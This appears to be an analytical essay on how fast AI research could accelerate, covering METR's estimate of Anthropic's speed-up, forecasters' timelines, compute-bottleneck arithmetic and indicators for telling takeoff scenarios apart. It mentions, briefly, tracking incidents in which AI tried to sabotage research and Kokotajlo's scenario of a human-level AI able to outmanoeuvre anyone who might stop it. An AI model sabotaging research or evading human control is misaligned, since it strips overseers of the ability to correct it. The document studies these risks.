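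Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's assessment the day it appeared, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what is causing the speed-up would help competitors go faster. That is a real risk, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position. McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and where it stands against the threshold.

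OpenAI has been more open about one technical measure, the prediction error of its models in pre-training. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published how this error has fallen over time and asked others to do the same.

### How forecasters reacted

METR's estimate surprised many of the people who forecast AI progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to thezvi, who made only a small update himself. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group estimates that METR's findings imply an AI-attributable pace of 1.7 times the historical rate, which is roughly 1.9 with a fifth of the increase over the historical rate removed. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of a pace that high in November at less than 4%, even in its most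 aggressive forecast.

Its forecasters now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This is roughly AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

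| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI has raised the pace to 1.7 | February 2027 |

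These methods agree fairly closely, but several use the same data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date also comes only from simulations that had reached 1.7 by November 2026. These make up at most 4% of the group's simulations and have the most favourable assumptions. Lifland and colleagues get a later date when they also require a pace of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly. If Tadepalli's division is right and the AI-attributable pace is 1.4, the selection would be less extreme and the date would probably move later again.

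Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's data on automation. As thezvi quotes him, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Christiano puts the probability of the same outcome at about one in three, which allows much more for obstacles than a simple extrapolation does.

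Sceptics can accept that Anthropic has sped up and still doubt that this will lead to further speed-ups. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is compatible with both Erdil's 10–20% probability of a software-only singularity and Naam's view that the feedback loop is weak. The forecasts also cover different events, since a company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still be limited by chips.

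### From twice as fast to three times as fast

For a fast takeoff, the pace has to average three times the old pace over a whole year, so reaching that level briefly isn't enough. If it is now twice the old pace and rises steadily, it has to reach four times the old pace by the end of the year.

Software would have to provide most of the increase. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software and hardware each brought half of past progress. On that assumption, if hardware's contribution has stayed the same, an overall pace of 1.9 times the earlier one means that software is improving 2.8 times as fast as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9). An overall pace of 3 requires software to improve five times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic would need about 2.9 times as much research labour to go from 2.8 to five with the same experiment compute, or 1.8 times as much of both. Neither seems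 far-fetched if AI agents keep improving, but the second option needs 80% more experiment compute, beyond whatever increase the earlier trend would bring.

If labour replaces compute less easily, a twofold speed-up is much weaker evidence about whether a threefold one is possible. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour on fixed compute could not raise the software pace above the earlier ceiling of 2.2. Anthropic could have reached a pace of 2.8 only if its experiment compute had also grown to at least 1.3 times its earlier trend. Reaching 5 would then require at least 2.3 times that trend, however many AI researchers the company had.

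## Indicators that would tell the two worlds apart

A useful indicator has to change before a fast takeoff happens, and the two views have to predict different readings for it. If a company made three years of progress in one year, that would show a fast takeoff was possible, but it would already have happened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, but warns that many of them record only automation that has already happened.

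### How much one reading should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a reading should change someone's mind:

odds after the reading = odds before × (chance of the reading if compute limits progress ÷ chance of it if software can take off on existing chips)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the two views even odds, and a new reading is twice as likely if compute limits progress as if it doesn't. The odds become 2:1 in favor of the compute view, or a probability of about 67%. A reading that is equally likely on both views leaves the odds at 1:1, however striking it looks.

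Related indicators are easy to double-count. In 2026, chip rents rose, AI companies rationed what they sold and memory makers sold out well in advance, all because of a surge in demand for AI. If each were twice as likely on the compute view, treating them as independent would move even odds to 8:1, or 89%. But someone who already knows that rents have risen should expect rationing on either view, so the rationing might be only 1.1 times as likely on the compute view. If the rise in rents had moved the probability from 50% to 67%, the rationing would then raise it only to 69%. Anthropic's benchmark scores, staff surveys and code output overlap in the same way, because they all describe one company using the same tools.

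### Seven indicators

| Indicator | If compute limits progress | If software can take off on existing chips | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-attributable acceleration while compute grows steadily | Levels off below 3 times the old pace | Passes 3 times the old pace and stays there | 1.4 to 1.7 times at Anthropic, with growth in experiment compute unknown (October 2026) |
| Experiment compute per researcher | Has to grow faster for research to speed up | Can stay on its old trend while research speeds up | No public figure. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI rose 1.6-fold while token use rose 124-fold (2026) |
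| Split of compute between research and customers | Research may gain chips, mainly for experiments | Research may gain chips, mainly to run AI researchers | About half for customers at OpenAI (2025) |
| Chip rental prices | Rise | Probably also rise | $4.50 an hour for an H100 at Nebius, up from $3.85 (1 October 2026) |
| Gap between leading and following developers | Reflects differences in compute | Widens as the leader's own models speed up its research | Open models four months behind closed ones on average (January to May 2026) |
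| Revenue before full automation | Likely to reach trillions of dollars a year | Could still be much smaller | $30 billion a year at Anthropic (first quarter of 2026) |
| Pretraining perplexity for a given amount of training compute | Falls faster only if experiment compute grows faster | Falls faster on the old compute trend | OpenAI published its own record and asked others to follow (November 2026) |

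Chip rental prices are the easiest of these indicators to follow but among the least informative, because a laboratory with many AI researchers will pay more for chips whether or not experiments limit research. It will need the chips to test the researchers' ideas if experiments are the limit, and to run the researchers if they aren't. Rental prices would be informative if they fell without a jump in chip supply while the leading companies' progress kept accelerating, because progress would then need fewer chips than the compute view implies.

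Even in a slow takeoff, the gap between leaders and followers would widen if a leader stopped selling access to its best models, because followers would have less to copy. Comparing two leaders with similar amounts of compute, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would avoid much of this problem. If progress depends mainly on chips, the two should stay close together, so if one pulled far ahead, the most likely explanation would be better software.

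The first three indicators in the table are the most informative, because they bear directly on whether labour can replace compute.

### Acceleration while compute grows steadily

To measure AI-attributable acceleration, an analyst compares the recent growth of capability scores with an earlier baseline, then subtracts any speedup due to faster growth in compute or to other causes such as hiring or new data. Outsiders can make the comparison with public models, but they need a developer's records of training compute, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency to do the subtractions.

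The last step is difficult even with full access, because several changes often happen at once. Epoch AI notes that when reasoning models arrived and capabilities sped up, developers were also using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and using more compute to run their models. The timing alone isn't enough to identify which change caused the speed-up.

A randomised trial, in which some people work with AI and others without it, would separate these causes better. But such trials are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) found that its newer trial with software developers gave an unreliable estimate, because more developers declined to take part to avoid working without AI. Their absence probably made the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure the time spent by developers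 who used several agents at once.

A result could still change a reasonable person's mind if a company published its experiment compute. Suppose compute had stayed on its old trend, and labour and compute have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, as in the earlier examples. Each pace of software progress then requires a minimum elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ), below which even unlimited labour couldn't produce that pace.

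| Software pace compared with the old pace | Minimum σ with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 0.50 |
| 2.8 times | 0.56 |
| 5 times | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 0.74 |

On the earlier assumptions about hardware, Anthropic's software is improving about 2.8 times as fast as before. If the company showed that it reached this pace without extra experiment compute, σ would have to be at least 0.56, and a sceptic who had assumed 0.5 should give up that assumption. If AI had also increased research labour tenfold, σ would have to be about 0.74, which is just high enough for a fast takeoff on fixed chips.

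A second measurement, taken after AI labour had grown much further, would be even more informative. As labour rises from 10 to 1,000 times its original level on the same compute, the software pace barely changes at σ = 0.5 but more than quadruples at σ = 0.83. If the pace hardly changed while the AI workforce kept multiplying, research would have run into some limit, though that limit might not be compute.

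### Experiment compute per researcher

A developer can calculate this figure from its chip cluster records and staff lists, but it has to make two choices that affect the result.

One choice is how to count experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ were at opposite extremes depending on whether they measured raw compute or the number of tests near the scale of the largest models, so a company would have to report both. The other is whether to count only human researchers. If each person directs many AI agents, experiment compute per person may rise while compute per agent falls. Dividing by human headcount is simpler because nobody has to decide how many agents equal one person.

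The figure would help to settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR over how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. He infers that Anthropic added experiment compute beyond its old trend because AI gave it a reason to. Suppose Anthropic ended up with twice the experiment compute that the trend implied. With the same weights and a σ of 1, the extra compute alone would make software progress 1.37 times as fast. For progress to be 2.8 times as fast, AI and other changes would have had to multiply research labour by about 3.7, or by about 6.5 if experiment compute had stayed on trend. Finding that it had stayed on trend would support METR's larger estimate of AI's contribution and make further acceleration on existing chips more plausible.

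The small rise in the number of experiments at OpenAI could reflect either a shortage of chips or unhelpful agents. Records of how long finished experiments waited for chips would separate these explanations. Long waits would indicate a shortage, while idle chips would point to another cause.

The randomised experiment that Cunningham and colleagues proposed would be better evidence than any of these records. If teams given more chips clearly outperformed teams given more AI agents, and the result held across several kinds of research, supporters of a fast takeoff on existing chips should move toward the compute view.

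### How developers divide their compute

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record how much compute they use for experiments, each stage of training, evaluation, internal AI use and serving customers. A program could label each job when staff submit it to the cluster. They think this would be fairly easy because companies already track compute closely. They also consider the records very sensitive, because competitors could learn from them how many chips a company has and how productive its research is. Many leading developers stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

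A shift of compute from customers to research would show that a company expects research to be profitable, whichever view is right. The division of compute within research is more revealing, because it shows whether the company wants more AI researchers or more experiments. If AI researchers become cheaper relative to experiments by some factor, a company that spends efficiently multiplies its ratio of spending on AI researchers to spending on experiments by that factor to the power σ − 1. The table shows the ratio after AI researchers become ten times cheaper.

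| σ | Spending on AI researchers relative to experiments, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About one-third |
| 0.83 | About two-thirds |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 2.58 | About 38 times |

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI researchers should take up a smaller share of the research budget as they get cheaper, because the company soon has as many as it can use.

This test works only once AI does most of the research. Before then, AI's share of the budget grows on either view, because AI is taking over work from people. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding assistants' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold, but for this reason the growth doesn't favour either view. If AI's share kept growing after AI had replaced most human research labour, while the price of each unit of AI work kept falling, that would be strong evidence against a compute bottleneck. A steep fall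 in the share would be evidence for one, unless the company had run out of good ideas for its agents to work on.

### Other measures of automation

Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics also include tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys, software that records how researchers spend their time, and counts of incidents in which AI tried to sabotage research. Others track headcount, the share of research spending that goes to compute, and which actions AI may take without human approval.

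Compute's share of research spending is easy to calculate, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on staff, so compute's share is 80%. If chip rents rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86%. Growing headcount, meanwhile, doesn't show that full automation is far off. AI might make people more valuable until it can replace them completely, so a company could keep hiring right up to that point.

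Individual contributions by AI are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) points out that the many reports of AI solving difficult optimisation problems are biased towards successes, and that these contributions are hard to compare with the human effort spent on the same problems.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of this bias because it keeps a record of every improvement. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Fairly simple changes, such as switching to a faster software library, accounted for a speedup of about 21-fold.

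AI agents shared the credit with people for four of the records. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, although one agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Recent human records were not very different, so four examples can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The list also leaves out failed attempts by both agents and people, which can be most of the work. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours, and that contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

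Agents have since done better on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents working on this version for two weeks in May. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human best of 2,990, and it took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. The agents could run that many tests because each took little more than an hour on a single chip. Nobody could run 10,000 tests on full-size models, so this success doesn't show that agents can do without experiments.

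A later comparison by Prime Intellect measured agents against a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. It made half of that progress in the first day, which fits the usual pattern of researchers finding the easiest improvements first.

Ideas from the speedrun matter for takeoff speed mainly if they work at full scale. One human invention from it, the Muon optimiser, worked at that scale, and developers later used it in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. If developers regularly adopted methods that agents had invented in small tests, small experiments would be replacing some of the large ones, which would strengthen the case for a fast takeoff on existing chips.

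### Getting the figures from companies

A few companies hold most of the useful data and have reasons to keep it private. Larsen and Dean propose that developers log every job and publish totals that an auditor could check. Chan and colleagues instead recommend that companies report the split of their compute, and compute's share of their research spending, to governments in confidence, possibly as an industry-wide average. They worry that companies might understate automation to avoid regulation, and suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data.

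An industry average would hide the most important event, a single company pulling ahead. A company could instead publish an index of its experiment compute, set to 100 in October 2025. The index would show whether growth had sped up without revealing how many chips the company had, and an auditor could check it against the cluster's records.

Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which ETV Bharat notes is separate from METR's assessment. These evaluators could check compute records if their agreements allowed it. thezvi goes further, supporting journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

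OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, that developers publish their pretraining perplexity over time, asks for less. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it had treated eight tokens as equally likely each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

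Outsiders can use perplexity to measure software progress if developers publish it together with training compute. If a developer needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain perplexity last year and needs 10²⁴ this year, its pretraining methods have become ten times as efficient. Without the compute figure, nobody outside the company could tell better software from a bigger training run. Companies would also have to test their models on the same new text and correct for the different ways they divide text into tokens.

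The measure covers only pretraining, so it would miss gains from reinforcement learning or better tools, and a model that predicts text better isn't always more useful. But perplexity changes gradually, and it lacks the maximum score that models soon reach on many benchmarks. If several developers' efficiency began to double faster and faster while their experiment compute stayed on trend, that would be good early evidence for a software explosion.

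### GDP and revenue

Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is a poor measure of takeoff because the decisive events could happen before growth speeds up. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. An AI system might become good at politics or war before it became cheap and versatile enough to transform the economy. Growth could also lag because new products take years to spread and governments might keep the best AI for themselves.

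He gives a historical comparison. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

In another of his examples, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and uses them to build an AI as capable as a person. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it barely affects the economy, but it is clever enough to outmanoeuvre anyone who might stop it. Economic output then grows gradually, partly because getting more compute takes time. This takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test of output doublings, even though people lost control early on.

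Christiano's revenue test gives an earlier signal because it uses what AI earns before growth becomes explosive. The slow view predicts annual revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars by then, while the fast view is compatible with almost any lower figure. He therefore suggested spreading the fast view's probability evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion then rules out a third of that range and favours the slow view by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic's $30 billion a year rules out about 58% and favours it by a factor of 2.4, which would move someone from even odds to about 70% for the slow view.

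AI revenue in the trillions would be much stronger evidence against a fast takeoff than the small sums that both sides should have expected. A critic objected that the fast view implies nothing about the revenue of today's AI, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive substance decays, and that this isn't a flaw in either. The critic also thought it had long been obvious that AI could earn at least $1 billion, since translation alone was a far larger business. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that weaker AI won't transform the world first, so high enough revenue has to count against that view at some point. The critic is right that small sums don't settle the question.

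Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, which doesn't require any one company to have sped up. For example, suppose one company earns 9 units and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 1 unit and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

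If Anthropic's $30 billion in revenue grew tenfold a year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion by the end of 2027. If AI fully automated research that year, as some forecasters think possible, revenue would probably still be below the tens of trillions that the slow view predicts. This test can show how fast takeoff is but not why. Low revenue followed by a sudden takeoff would refute Christiano's original argument, but the takeoff could still have needed new chips.

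### Other causes of a slowdown

If AI progress levelled off in 2027, the cause could be a shortage of chips, a shortage of data, a deliberate pause or slow human review. The best way to tell these apart is to watch what happens when a developer suddenly gets many more chips for research, for example by renting a competitor's data centre. If compute was the limit, progress should speed up within months. If it doesn't, something else was probably holding it back.

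**Data shortages.** A lack of text would show first in pretraining, where perplexity would improve less than expected from the extra compute. Programming and mathematics would suffer less, because models can be trained on problems with checkable answers. A chip shortage would slow progress in those subjects too, since this training takes a lot of compute. But the two causes can be hard to separate. A company that has run out of good text may use its chips to generate more, and will then be short of chips because it is short of data. Records of how the company used its chips would reveal this.

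**Deliberate pauses.** AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, the year Amodei called for a slowdown. A pause usually has a start date and affects some companies more than others, whereas a chip shortage builds gradually and affects everyone who buys chips. A pause also frees chips, which a company can leave idle or use to serve customers, while in a shortage every working chip is busy. A company that couldn't get enough chips might call the delay a safety decision, so how it uses its chips is better evidence than what it announces. Analysts should also mark pauses before fitting a trend, because a two-month pause can make the yearly pace look about a sixth slower.

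**Human review.** AI can produce research faster than people can check it. METR's *Notes* summarise a finding from March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automated tests, so people still have to find the bad ones. If review is the limit, finished work would wait for approval while chips sit idle, and time-tracking software would show researchers spending a growing share of their day reading AI output. A company could test this by letting AI do one kind of task without approval. If that work sped up on the same chips and its quality held, review had been the bottleneck.

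Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all AI research while one remaining human task, such as setting the overall direction, held back the whole process. Automating that task might greatly speed up progress but barely change most measures of automation. Supplying new chips in quantity takes years of construction, but a company can drop a review requirement in a day, so a slowdown caused by human review could end with very little warning.
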